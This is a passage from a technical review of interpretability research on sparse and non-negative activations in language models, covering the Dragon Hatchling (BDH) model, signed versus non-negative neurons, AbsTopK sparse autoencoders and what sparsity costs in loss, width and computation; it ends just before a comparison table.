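The models discussed so far give much better evidence about sparsity than about non-negativity. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) make stronger claims for non-negativity than anyone else in this field. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, they present their model, BDH, as a link between transformers and the brain. They claim that parts of it each have a single meaning, even in versions with fewer than 100 million parameters. Their main evidence concerns connections between pairs of neurons rather than single neurons.

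BDH comes in two versions. The first is mainly theoretical, and its neurons signal to each other over individual connections. The researchers, at the AI company Pathway, ran their experiments on the second, BDH-GPU, which is built to run fast on graphics processors.

### One token through the model

BDH-GPU has n neurons, which communicate through a much shorter vector of d numbers. In a model with 25 million parameters, n is 32,768 and d is 256. Nearly all the parameters are in three matrices, which are the same in every layer. E turns the n activations into d numbers, and Dx and Dy each turn d numbers back into n.

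Each layer takes a token's short vector v and replaces it in four steps:

x = x₀ + ReLU(Dx v)

a = Σₛ (xₛ · Ux) vₛ

y = ReLU(Dy LN(a)) ⊙ x

new v = LN(E y)

Here x₀ is the value of x in the layer below, and s runs over all earlier tokens. U rotates or shrinks the activations according to how far back token s is. LN is a LayerNorm without a learned scale or constant, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

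The second step is attention. A standard transformer computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, then passes the query-key match scores through a softmax. BDH uses the activations x as both queries and keys and leaves out the softmax, which makes its attention linear.

Suppose a model has four neurons and d is 2. Ignoring LN and U, and starting with x₀ at zero, a token with v = (1, −1) might go through the first layer like this:

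| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read v | Dx v = (2, −1, −1, 1), and the ReLU removes the negative values | x = (2, 0, 0, 1) |
| Attend | an earlier token with x = (1, 3, 0, 0) and v = (0.5, 1) gets a score of 2 × 1 = 2 | a = (1, 2) |
| Gate | Dy a = (1, 3, 2, −1), the ReLU gives (1, 3, 2, 0), and multiplying by x silences neurons 2 and 3 | y = (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Write | neuron 1's column in E is (0.5, −1) | new v = (1, −2) |

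An earlier token that shares no active neurons with the current one gets a score of zero, so it contributes nothing to the attention output. Because the third step multiplies by x, a neuron can be active in y only if it is also active in x.

Both x and y are non-negative, but the short vector v and the three matrices have entries of both signs, which lets neurons inhibit each other. The match scores can also be negative because U typically includes a rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of activations by an angle that depends on distance. For example, rotating the pair (1, 0) by 120 degrees gives (−0.5, 0.87), so two tokens with identical positive activations can have a negative score.

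BDH has no TopK step, and Kosowski and colleagues did not penalise activity during training, so the energy argument for non-negativity does not directly apply. They report that activations nevertheless became sparse, with about 5 per cent non-zero, though they give this figure for y in one place and for x in another. In a model with 49,152 neurons, 5 per cent is about 2,460 active neurons, compared with eight per layer in the Sparse Transformer. Anyone who wants to know what a BDH layer did at one token must therefore examine many more neurons.

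The equations also differ slightly from the published code. In the equations, x accumulates, so a neuron that is active in one layer stays active in all later layers. The code computes x from scratch in each layer and accumulates v instead, so neurons can switch off.

### What a synapse is

In BDH, attention's memory of earlier tokens can be written as a table with an entry for every ordered pair of neurons. Kosowski and colleagues call each entry a synapse. At every token, the synapse from neuron i to neuron j grows by the activation of i in y, taken from the layer below, times the activation of j in x. This resembles Hebbian learning, a theory from neuroscience often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together".

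In the example, y is (2, 0, 0, 0) after the first layer, and x is (4, 0, 0, 3) in the second layer. The synapse from neuron 1 to neuron 4 therefore grows by 2 × 3 = 6, and the one from neuron 1 to itself grows by 2 × 4 = 8. The other 14 synapses do not change. If neuron 4 fires at a later token, attention retrieves neuron 1's contribution in proportion to the strength of the synapse between them.

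A synapse starts at zero for each new text and changes as the model reads, so it is not a weight. It also differs from an activation because it accumulates contributions from everything the model has read so far in the text, although U can make older contributions fade.

BDH-GPU never stores this table, which would have 2.4 billion entries per layer with 49,152 neurons. The model keeps a compressed version, roughly the table multiplied by E, with 256 rows instead of 49,152. To study synapses, Kosowski and colleagues reconstructed the table afterwards from the activations.

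A reconstructed synapse records how often and how strongly two neurons fired together, but the model never uses it in isolation. The 49,152 columns of E share only 256 dimensions, so they overlap, and whatever the model retrieves through one synapse is mixed with traces of others. Kosowski and colleagues treat these traces as noise and show mathematically that a ReLU with a negative offset can filter them out in simple cases, much as negative biases did in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues.

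### Why positive vectors might be mixtures of concepts

A vector without negative entries can be read as a mixture of concepts, for example 0.7 parts currency and 0.3 parts Britain. An entry of −0.3 parts Britain would be much harder to interpret. Kosowski and colleagues suggest that a mixture can represent either several related concepts or uncertainty between unrelated ones. To measure certainty, they compare the sum of a vector's entries with its Euclidean length. Both are 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0), but (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has a sum of 1 and a length of 0.5, so it represents a less certain state.

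"The Dragon Hatchling" also argues that linear attention can easily tell positive vectors apart. Suppose two tokens in a model with 32,768 neurons each put 10 per cent of their activity into a different neuron and spread the rest evenly over the others. They share about 90 per cent of their activity, yet each matches itself about 330 times as strongly as it matches the other. This is because the match score multiplies the two tokens' activations at each neuron and adds up the products, so a few strong activations in the same neurons count for far more than thousands of weak ones.

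Kosowski and colleagues give a reason why the concepts of language should fit into positive vectors. They start from the idea that attention measures how similar two tokens are, on a scale from 0 to 1. One can represent each token by a vector of length 1 so that the dot product of any two vectors equals their similarity. Since no dot product is negative, they say, one can rotate all the vectors together until none has a negative entry.

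This holds for up to four vectors, given enough dimensions, but not in general. In Lovász's umbrella, five vectors of length 1 form a ring, and each has a dot product of about 0.62 with its two neighbours and 0 with the other two. If none of the vectors had negative entries, two with a dot product of 0 could never be non-zero in the same coordinate. Any three of the five include two that are not neighbours, so only two neighbours at a time could share a coordinate. Each vector would have to divide its squared length of 1 between the coordinates it shares with one neighbour and those it shares with the other. However they split it, the average dot product between neighbours would be at most 0.5, which is less than 0.62, so no rotation can make all five vectors non-negative.

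This gap may matter little in practice, since a model can probably work with approximate similarities. The bigger problem is that the argument, even if repaired, would show only that a positive code exists. Kosowski and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether such a code is natural for language, and write that they are "generally inclined to assume" that it is.

A neuron in a positive code also doesn't have to stand for one concept. For problems where concepts don't naturally fit into positive vectors, Kosowski and colleagues propose using locality-sensitive hashing. Each neuron gets a random direction and fires when a token's vector points far enough in that direction. The similarity of two tokens is the number of active neurons they share. All activations are 0 or 1, and attention works well for some purposes. But because the directions are random, we have no reason to expect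 any single neuron to have a recognisable meaning. So a model could benefit from positive activations without becoming easier to interpret.

### The currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues looked for interpretable synapses in a model trained to translate European Parliament transcripts between English and Spanish, Portuguese or French. The model has 49,152 neurons, eight layers and four attention heads, each with its own quarter of the neurons. In one head of the fifth layer, they searched for synapses whose values separated sentences containing a concept from sentences without it. They found one synapse that strengthens when the model reads the name of a currency, and another that does so for countries.

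The currency synapse responds to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so spelling alone does not explain its behaviour. However, most of the examples in the paper are versions of a single sentence about the dollar and the pound.

To test the currency synapse, the researchers had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. They compared the synapse's values on the two sets using a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every currency sentence with every politics sentence. The currency sentence had the higher value in 2,368 of the 2,500 pairs, or 95 per cent. The probability of such a result by chance (p) is below 10⁻¹⁴.

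The paper also gives a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, which is probably a mistake. This statistic rescales the share of pairs to run from −1 to 1, so it should be 2 × 2,368/2,500 − 1, or 0.89. A correlation of 0.86 would correspond to 2,325 pairs and a p of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is above the reported limit. Correcting the figure makes the result slightly stronger.

A search over many synapses can easily find one that fits by luck. A head with 12,288 neurons has at least 151 million synapses. If their values were random, about 800 of them would perfectly separate any ten sentences from any other ten. But a synapse that fit by luck should do no better than chance on new sentences. Even if the search had used the same 100 sentences as the test, the probability of any synapse doing this well by luck would be below two in a million (10⁻¹⁴ × 151 million). The currency synapse almost certainly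 distinguishes these two kinds of sentence.

It is less certain what this synapse responds to, because the comparison sentences were about politics in general, and a synapse for banking, trade or prices might have passed the same test. Kosowski and colleagues do not report any test of the country synapse.

A synapse can also be interpretable when the neurons it connects are not. Suppose one neuron fires on currencies and fishing, and another on currencies and religion. The synapse between them grows only when both fire, which is mostly on currencies. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found work in much the same way, so the currency synapse is compatible with superposition.

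Kosowski and colleagues attribute the synapse's selectivity to sparse activations. Sparsity would help, because two neurons that each fire independently on 5 per cent of tokens fire together on only 0.25 per cent. But sparsity would make synapses selective even if the neurons had no clear meaning.

The paper also lacks the comparisons needed to tell whether the design made the model more readable. Kosowski and colleagues do not report a random sample of synapses or a similar search in an ordinary transformer, where multiplying the activations of pairs of neurons would also give an enormous number of candidates. They also did not test how changing a synapse affects the translation. For example, removing the currency synapse's contribution from the model's memory could show whether the model relies on it to remember that a sentence is about money. Pathway's online explainer, *What emerges in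 trained BDH models*, also uses the currency synapse as its example.

Kosowski and colleagues also do not examine what neurons or synapses respond to when they are only weakly active. This matters because each layer ends with a LayerNorm, so weak activity in y can have a full-sized effect when nothing stronger is present, as it can in SoLU models.

### Less activity on repeated letters

A second experiment examined how many neurons fire. Kosowski and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 65,536 neurons on an artificial task. Each input began with the same 13 letters, followed by a random eight-letter word repeated eight times. The first appearance of the word is unpredictable, but a model that retains it can predict every repetition.

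In the second layer, between 4 and 7.5 per cent of the entries of y were non-zero while the model was memorising the word. The share fell to about 2.5 per cent, or roughly 1,600 neurons, during the repetitions. The change was largest among neurons that the position embedding rotates slowly, which are better suited to keeping information over long distances.

Kosowski and colleagues conclude that fewer neurons fire when the input is predictable. They compare this to the brain, which saves energy when fewer neurons fire. This pattern would help people interpret the model, because a burst of activity would mark the tokens where something new happened.

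Neurons in the higher layers were also active during the first 13 letters, even though these letters never change and should be easy to predict after training. So activity may depend less on surprise than on whether the model is preparing or updating its memory. The experiment covers only one artificial task and does not include an ordinary model for comparison.

### Joining two models

Kosowski and colleagues also present model merging as a benefit of separating concepts. They trained a model to translate between English and Spanish, then trained one copy further on French and another on Portuguese. They merged the two copies by placing their neurons side by side, which made a model twice as wide, and averaging the few parameters that don't belong to neurons.

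Without further training, the merged model translated into English nearly as well as the specialised ones. Its loss on French to English was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the copy trained on French. It did worse translating from English. Its loss on English to French was 0.77, compared with 0.31 for the French copy, and it mixed languages in sentences such as "C'está uma declaração clare".

This property is useful but weak evidence that each neuron has a single meaning. Both copies came from the same model, so they probably still used the short vector v in similar ways. Placing their neurons side by side adds their contributions to v, which could work just as well for neurons with several meanings.

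### Does it predict text as well as a transformer?

Kosowski and colleagues claim that BDH rivals transformers built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, when both have the same number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. If so, sparse and positive activations would do little harm to prediction. Their most detailed comparison covers six sizes from 25 to 800 million parameters. They trained every model on about 1.2 billion tokens of parliamentary transcripts in English, Polish and Czech, where each token is a single byte of text. They tuned dropout, a setting that limits overfitting, for the transformer at every size.

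An extended version of the model, which adds gates and combines predictions from every layer, matched the transformer at all six sizes. The Dragon Hatchling paper claims only that the basic version generally compares favourably. The best evidence of readability, the currency synapse, comes from the basic version, while the best evidence of performance comes from the extended one.

BDH can also need more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters. It applies the same matrices in all eight layers, so it uses each parameter eight times per token, while the transformer uses each one once. The largest BDH model therefore needs about 6.4 billion multiplications per token for its matrices, compared with roughly 0.8 billion for the transformer. Skipping inactive neurons could save much of this computation, but the paper does not report how much it saves in practice.

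The models also differ greatly in width. At the largest size, BDH has 1,048,576 neurons, which every layer reuses, while the transformer has 6,144 in each of its 28 MLP layers, about 172,000 in total. Extra width may itself make neurons more readable, so a fair test of BDH's readability would need a dense model of similar width as well as one with a similar loss.

### What others have done with it

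No independent team seems to have published a test of whether BDH's neurons or synapses are readable. Software Wrighter Lab's *Small Models (4/6)* (2026) introduces a hobbyist version trained on Shakespeare, with added inspection tools, and repeats the claim that its activations are interpretable.

CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a more careful replication. Its author trained a model with 25.3 million parameters on 100 million bytes of Polish text and reached a validation loss of 1.41. The author wanted only to check that the official design can be trained and can generate text in Polish, and calls the result a working baseline. The replication confirms that others can train BDH, but it doesn't test what the neurons mean.

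## What is lost when activations cannot be negative?

Some concepts have a meaningful negative, as cold is the negative of warm and criticism is the negative of praise. A neuron whose activations cannot be negative can represent only one end of such a scale, instead of both. One argument for non-negative activations is that a negative amount of a concept such as Britain is hard to interpret, but that argument does not apply to these concepts.

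### One signed neuron or two non-negative ones

Suppose a neuron's activation t measures temperature, from −1 for freezing to 1 for scorching. The neuron adds tv to the residual stream, where v is its value vector. Two ReLU neurons can add exactly the same thing, because

t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)

The first fires on warmth and has the value vector v. The second fires on cold and has the value vector −v. If the two neurons learn separate keys, they can also both fire at once:

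| Text | One signed neuron | Two non-negative neurons (warm, cold) |
|---|---|---|
| a scorching day | 0.9 | (0.9, 0) |
| an icy wind | −0.8 | (0, 0.8) |
| hot soup on a freezing night | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.8) |
| nothing about temperature | 0 | (0, 0) |

The signed neuron barely distinguishes the last two texts, but the pair separates them easily. Similarly, a pair of neurons for praise and criticism can distinguish a mixed review from a neutral one.

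Using a pair of neurons for each scale, one for each end, requires one extra neuron per scale. In the main Sparse Transformer, each token's vector has 256 numbers, so a neuron's key and value together contain 512 weights. If all 8,192 neurons in a layer represented scales, splitting them into pairs would add 4.2 million weights to that layer. The number of active neurons would hardly change, because usually only one end of a scale is present. Doubling the layer's width multiplies the number of possible firing patterns by almost exactly 256, the same factor as letting each of the eight active neurons take either sign.

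The two versions have about the same number of active neurons to look up at any one token. Across the whole model, the split version has twice as many neurons to describe, although each description is simpler. A reader may also miss that the neurons for warm and cold belong together unless they compare the neurons' value vectors, which point in opposite directions.

However, many features of text, such as being in Korean or containing an HTTP request, have no natural opposite. A signed neuron doesn't need negative values to represent Korean, so training can use them for an unrelated feature, as in the toy network that stored x₁ − x₂ in one hidden unit. The neuron then needs two descriptions, as many as two non-negative neurons would, and the reader must also remember which sign each description applies to. Whether signed neurons make a model easier to read therefore depends largely on how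 many of its features have natural opposites.

### The neuron that falls on "is" and "are"

It can be hard to tell whether a particular neuron represents a scale. The neuron for speech verbs in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* receives its highest inputs on verbs such as "whispered". Its lowest inputs are far below zero and occur mostly on "is" and "are". The two groups of verbs could be opposite ends of one scale, perhaps from action to description, or two unrelated features.

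To find an answer, the researchers examined the 20 of the neuron's 86 non-zero input weights whose removal most affected the model's predictions. They had a language model describe where each one mattered. Six of these weights raise the neuron's input on speech verbs. Three lower it on mental verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to commas and full stops, and the last three respond to narrower patterns, such as the word "as".

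The researchers attribute much of the drop on "is" and "are" to the punctuation weights, because in these stories the two words often come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. If so, the low end of the range partly reflects where "is" and "are" appear rather than an opposition between speaking and being. The function of the weights for mental verbs is clearer. They stop the neuron from firing on words that resemble speech verbs. Not all of the descriptions are reliable. The one for "would" and "could" accounts for only 27 per cent of its weight's effect, well below the researchers' standard of 75 per cent.

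The neuron doesn't seem to represent two features either, because the GELU turns both its typical inputs and its lowest ones into outputs close to zero. Its output therefore gives later layers almost no information about whether the word was "is" or another word that isn't a speech verb. It is probably best described as a one-sided detector with several conditions that keep it from firing. Replacing its GELU with a ReLU would change its output by at most 0.17.

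### Negative values in ordinary models

Even such small outputs can matter in other neurons. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each layer, the researchers picked the 1 per cent of neurons whose inputs were distributed least like a bell curve. They set any negative inputs to these neurons to zero before they reached the activation function.

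This greatly increased the models' prediction error. To get the same increase from the neurons whose inputs were distributed most like a bell curve, the researchers had to alter about 20 per cent of all neurons in Qwen, 35 per cent in Llama and 50 per cent in Mistral.

The two changes harmed different skills. On tests that ask a model to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, only the change to the unusual 1 per cent of neurons caused large drops in accuracy. But on eight tests of other skills, such as science and common sense, Llama's error rate rose more after the change to 40 per cent of the other neurons (about 11 percentage points) than after the change to the unusual ones (about 4 points).

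A neuron in a Pythia model suggests how negative inputs can carry information. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens, such as "for" and "the", whose vectors were similar when they reached the neuron but produced very different inputs to its activation function. In eight of the ten most extreme pairs, both inputs were negative. GELU would turn inputs of −0.75 and −3, for example, into −0.17 and −0.004, while ReLU would turn both into zero.

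So trained models do use the negative range, and someone who looks only at strong positive activations will miss part of what the model does. But this doesn't show that a model needs the range. Kong and colleagues altered models that had already learned to rely on it. A model trained with ReLUs has to learn grammar in some other way, and in Shazeer's comparison, the ReLU and GELU models predicted text about equally well.

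The experiment also provides little evidence about large negative activations. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers. Kong and colleagues changed only the first, so the second can still make the activation strongly negative.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. If we flip the signs of the value vector and of the weights that produce the second of the two numbers the neuron multiplies, its activation changes sign on every input but the model behaves the same. We therefore can't assume that a positive activation means a concept is present and a negative one means it is absent.

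One study examined six neurons from the last layers of OLMo-7B, chosen because they seemed likely to be interpretable. In many of them, activations of one sign reached much larger magnitudes than those of the other, and were often easier to interpret too.

One of the six neurons has a negative activation if the context calls for an expression of time but the model is not yet predicting "when". This negative activation raises the probability of "when". If the context does not call for an expression of time, the activation is positive and lowers that probability.

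A second neuron does the same for "again", but the texts that activate it are harder to explain. Positive activations make "again" less likely and often occur at punctuation marks where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". Negative activations make it more likely, but the strongest occur in contexts with no obvious connection to the word. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that, because the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, unrelated features sometimes push the residual stream away from "again" by accident, and the neuron corrects the error. On this account, the neuron's outputs form a scale even though the texts at its negative end have little in common.

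### Sparse autoencoders with signed features

Sparse autoencoders allow a cleaner test because researchers can change only the rule about signs. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue that non-negative autoencoders split a scale such as male to female into two features or lose one end of it. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the K activations furthest from zero, along with their signs. Given inputs of 3, 0.5, −0.5 and −4 and a K of 2, TopK keeps 3 and 0.5, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4. In one of their autoencoders, a single feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

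Zhu and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on two or more layers of four language models, with the same K and number of features. They report that AbsTopK reconstructed the models' activations more accurately in most settings. Across six further tests at eight layers, AbsTopK won 41 of the 48 comparisons, tied one and lost six. It won at every layer on two tests that switch off a few features and check whether a classifier changes in the intended way.

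They also claim that signed features are more interpretable, but their evidence is indirect. They left out AutoInterp because other researchers have questioned its reliability, and none of the six tests measures how well a person or a language model can describe a feature.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the comparison with 4,096 features and a K of 40, and got more mixed results:

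| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, artificial data (lower is better) | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Reconstruction error, Pythia with 160 million parameters | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Reconstruction error, an image model | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Overlap in active features between two training runs, Pythia (higher is better) | 0.398 | 0.631 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier, Pythia (higher is better) | 0.381 | 0.330 |

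In the artificial data, features were negative as often as positive, and AbsTopK reduced the error considerably. On activations from real models, it increased the error slightly. One possible reason is that few features in those models are scales, so signed activations help little. But Nelson and colleagues think the disagreement with the earlier results may come from differences in training.

The signed features were more reproducible. When Nelson and colleagues retrained the autoencoders from a different random start, the two AbsTopK versions agreed on which features were active in Pythia much more often than the non-negative versions did. This matters for interpretation because a feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run.

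The last row of the table contradicts the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose signed features did better on this kind of test. Nelson and colleagues note that the test may favour TopK because it sets features to zero. Zero clearly means "absent" only when a feature can't be negative. On a scale from male to female, for example, zero is the midpoint. But this should also have put AbsTopK at a disadvantage in the earlier experiments, so it doesn't explain why the two teams' results differ.

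One signed feature can represent what would take two non-negative ones, so AbsTopK effectively has up to twice the capacity of TopK for the same number of features. Where AbsTopK performs better, a TopK autoencoder with more features might match it. If so, non-negativity would increase the number of features needed without limiting what the autoencoder can represent.

### Changing only the sign in a language model

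An autoencoder describes a model that has already been trained, so these results don't show how the sign constraint affects what a language model learns. Comparisons between whole models tend to mix the effects of non-negativity and sparsity. Yang and colleagues' switch from GELUs to ReLUs also made activations much sparser, and Korznikov and colleagues used ReLUs in all their models.

Removing the ReLU from the Sparse Transformer would probably not show what is lost when activations cannot be negative. Zhu and colleagues point out that a ReLU is redundant with TopK whenever at least K inputs are positive. With 8,192 neurons and a K of 8, this should almost always be true, so TopK would select only positive values anyway. A fair test would have to change the selection rule. Researchers could train a second model, with the same width and data, that keeps the eight activations furthest from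 zero, whether positive or negative. They could then compare the two models' losses and how readable their neurons are.

Some evidence suggests that signed neurons do not prevent small circuits. Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, whose gated neurons can take either sign. Circuits of these neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. But a small circuit only narrows down which neurons to interpret, and someone would still have to work out what each neuron's positive and negative activations mean.

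### Inhibition with positive activations

A model with non-negative activations can still represent evidence against something, because its weights can be negative. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 2 connects to a second neuron with a weight of −1.5. It lowers the second neuron's input by 3. If that input would otherwise have been 2, it becomes −1, and a ReLU turns that into zero. A value vector can lower the score of a possible next token in the same way.

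A non-negative neuron always pushes in the same direction, but when a neuron's activation can also be negative, the reader has to check its sign at each token to know which outputs the neuron favours.

Interpreting a model still requires understanding inhibition, even if no activation is negative. Kosowski and colleagues describe the Dragon Hatchling, whose activations are all positive, as a network with one circuit for excitation and another for inhibition. They also report that one of four sub-matrices in the model's encoder lacks the heavy tail of large positive values found in the others and seems to be inhibitory, but they do not analyse it. A list of active neurons would not show what that sub-matrix does, because neurons that suppress others have positive activations, just like neurons that excite them.

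## What does sparsity cost in loss, width and computation?

A layer that can use only a few neurons at a time has fewer ways to respond to its input, so the model usually predicts text less well unless the layer also has more neurons. SoLU models without the extra LayerNorm, for example, performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Korznikov and colleagues measured this trade-off more systematically, using 35 models that cover every combination of seven layer widths and five limits on how many neurons can fire.

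### Trading active neurons for width

Two numbers describe the layers of each model. M is the width as a multiple of 256, the length of the residual stream vector, so a layer with M = 32 has 8,192 neurons. K is the number of neurons that can fire at each token, which is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The loss on held-out stories roughly follows

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Both exponents are small, so a large change to a layer has little effect on the loss. Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, a rise of about 3 per cent. The layer must be about 2.3 times as wide to cancel that rise. Korznikov and colleagues consider this increase in width moderate, and suggest that larger models could be very sparse and still predict text as well.

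The estimate is rough. Given the uncertainty in the two exponents, the true factor could be from about two to three. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main Sparse Transformer (M = 32, K = 8), which reached 1.466. That 1.7 per cent error is more than half the size of the 3 per cent effect. The exponents could also differ for larger models or more varied text, since every model has five layers and was trained on children's stories.

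The factor of 2.3 also compares one sparse model with another. The main Sparse Transformer is eight times as wide as the dense model that matches its loss, which has M = 4. The formula gives a similar ratio, about seven, if we set the dense model's K to all 1,024 of its neurons.

| | Dense model | Sparse Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Weights per MLP layer | 0.5 million | 4.2 million |
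| Multiplications per token in each MLP layer | at most 0.5 million | about 2.1 million |

The last row assumes that the computer skips every neuron that doesn't fire. Even then, the sparse layer needs about four times as many multiplications as the dense one. It must compute the inputs to all 8,192 neurons to find the eight largest, so it saves work only in the second matrix.

Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models already make their MLP layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation. But those models save computation because a router picks whole experts before the model computes any of their neurons. A TopK rule over individual neurons needs all their activations before it can pick the largest, so a large sparse model would probably need some kind of router as well.

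### Neurons that never fire

Extra width helps only if the extra neurons fire. Under a TopK rule, training updates a neuron's weights only on tokens where it is among the K neurons that fire, so a neuron that never fires gets no updates and tends to stay inactive.

Korznikov and colleagues call a neuron dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million validation tokens. To prevent this, they checked the neurons every 1,000 training steps and gave new random weights to any that had almost stopped firing. In the main model, 3.5 per cent of neurons were still dead at the end. With twice the width and the same K, the share was 22.9 per cent, and raising K to 16 at that width lowered it only to 15.7 per cent.

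Doubling the width therefore increased the number of working neurons by only about 60 per cent, from roughly 7,900 per layer to 12,600. This is why the researchers chose M = 32 for their main model. The rising share of dead neurons also makes the formula harder to extrapolate, because M includes them. If that share keeps rising with width, recovering the lost performance will take more neurons than the formula suggests.

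### Squeezing a sparse layer into a narrow one

A dense model can reach the same loss as a sparse one with an eighth of the neurons, presumably because each of its neurons serves several functions. To see how this might happen, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the Sparse Transformer's middle layer from the same inputs. It reached a normalised squared error of 0.078, where zero would be a perfect copy.

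For each sparse neuron, the researchers then measured the average activity of every dense neuron while the sparse neuron was firing. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of this activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of what a typical dense neuron responded to. The two figures are consistent, because linking each of the 8,192 sparse neurons to 20 dense neurons gives 163,840 links, an average of 160 per dense neuron.

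One dense neuron illustrates the mixing. The four sparse neurons that influenced it most fired on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and each predicted a different kind of next word. The "own" neuron, for instance, predicted words for parts of the body.

The figure of 150 may be too high. Eight sparse neurons can fire at once, so the average activity while one neuron fires includes responses to the other seven. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons which often fire together map to similar groups of dense neurons. Two sparse neurons that fire on the same tokens will have similar averages whatever the dense layer does.

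The weights provide some separate support. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the key and value vectors of the sparse neurons linked to it, giving more weight to stronger links. The averages had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own vectors, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links. So a neuron with many meanings can be approximately a weighted sum of neurons with one meaning each.

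In this experiment, a dense layer has to copy a sparse one. A dense model trained directly on text reaches the same loss, but it might use different features.

### What superposition saves in theory

The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly stored and reproduced features. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how many neurons a network needs to compute new features from old ones. For example, the feature "German legal text" is present when "German" and "legal" are both present. They studied networks that compute many such combinations at once on inputs where only a few features are present.

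To compute m combinations, a network needs a number of neurons that grows at least as fast as √(m log m). The proof counts the bits needed to specify which combinations the network computes. There are so many possible lists of combinations that this takes on the order of m log m bits, which the weights must encode. A layer that maps n neurons to n neurons has n² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight, n² must be at least about m log m. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit.

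Merely storing m features takes far fewer neurons, on the order of log m. The proofs leave constant factors open, but setting them to 1 illustrates the difference for a million features:

| Task | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Store the features in superposition | about 20 |
| Compute the features in superposition | about 4,500 |
| Compute the features with one neuron each | 1,000,000 |

*Compressed Computation* (2025) interprets these results as evidence that models face strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible. Adler and Shavit think large models use at least hundreds of millions of features, so giving each its own neuron would make the models much bigger.

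Wide, sparse layers compare better with narrow ones if we count information instead of neurons. A million combinations need at least about 20 million bits under the same assumptions. A neuron that computes a single combination needs only two input connections, and specifying two inputs out of a million takes 40 bits, so a million such neurons need 40 million bits. A very wide layer with few connections per neuron therefore need not contain much more information than a narrow layer in superposition. The Sparse Transformer doesn't benefit from this, because it connects every neuron to all 256 numbers in the residual stream.

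In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how superposition affects the benefit of making a model larger. They used a toy network much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with a hidden layer of m numbers. They controlled how many features the network stored by changing a term in the training rule that shrinks or restores the weights.

With little superposition, the network stores the most common features well and leaves out the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2 and the network stores the first m features, the total frequency of the rest falls roughly as 1/m^0.2. Doubling m then lowers the loss by only 13 per cent.

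With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between the features' directions. When many directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m. Doubling m therefore halves the loss for many patterns of feature frequency. At the same m, networks with more superposition had lower loss. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and match the toy model's predictions.

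In a language model, m corresponds to the length of the residual stream vector, which the Sparse Transformer leaves unrestricted. Its eightfold width therefore accounts for sparsity in the MLP neurons only. A design that also prevented superposition in the residual stream would probably have to be much wider.

### Sparse models built for speed

Many engineers want sparse activations to reduce computation rather than to aid interpretability, since a computer can skip multiplications by zero. Their results make the drawbacks of sparsity look much smaller. In their 2022 "lazy neuron" study, Li, You and colleagues reported that only a small fraction of a transformer's neurons fire on any given token, even when the model isn't trained for sparsity. A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues argued in *ReLU Strikes Back* for using ReLUs in large models to exploit this sparsity.

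Some large models now have activations that are both fairly sparse and non-negative. Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters, squares the output of its ReLUs, so no neuron can have a negative activation. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that, on average, 92.7 per cent of activations in the model's MLP layers are zero. That still leaves about one neuron in 14 active, compared with one in a thousand in the Sparse Transformer. In a much smaller model with the same activation function as Nemotron-H, the share of zeros rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during training.

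In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained far sparser models on web text, with up to 2 billion parameters. The models used gated layers with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on the activations. Without the penalty, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer. With the paper's recommended penalty, it used fewer than 30.

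The table compares models trained with this penalty to ordinary models of the same size. Accuracy is the average over seven tests of reasoning and common sense.

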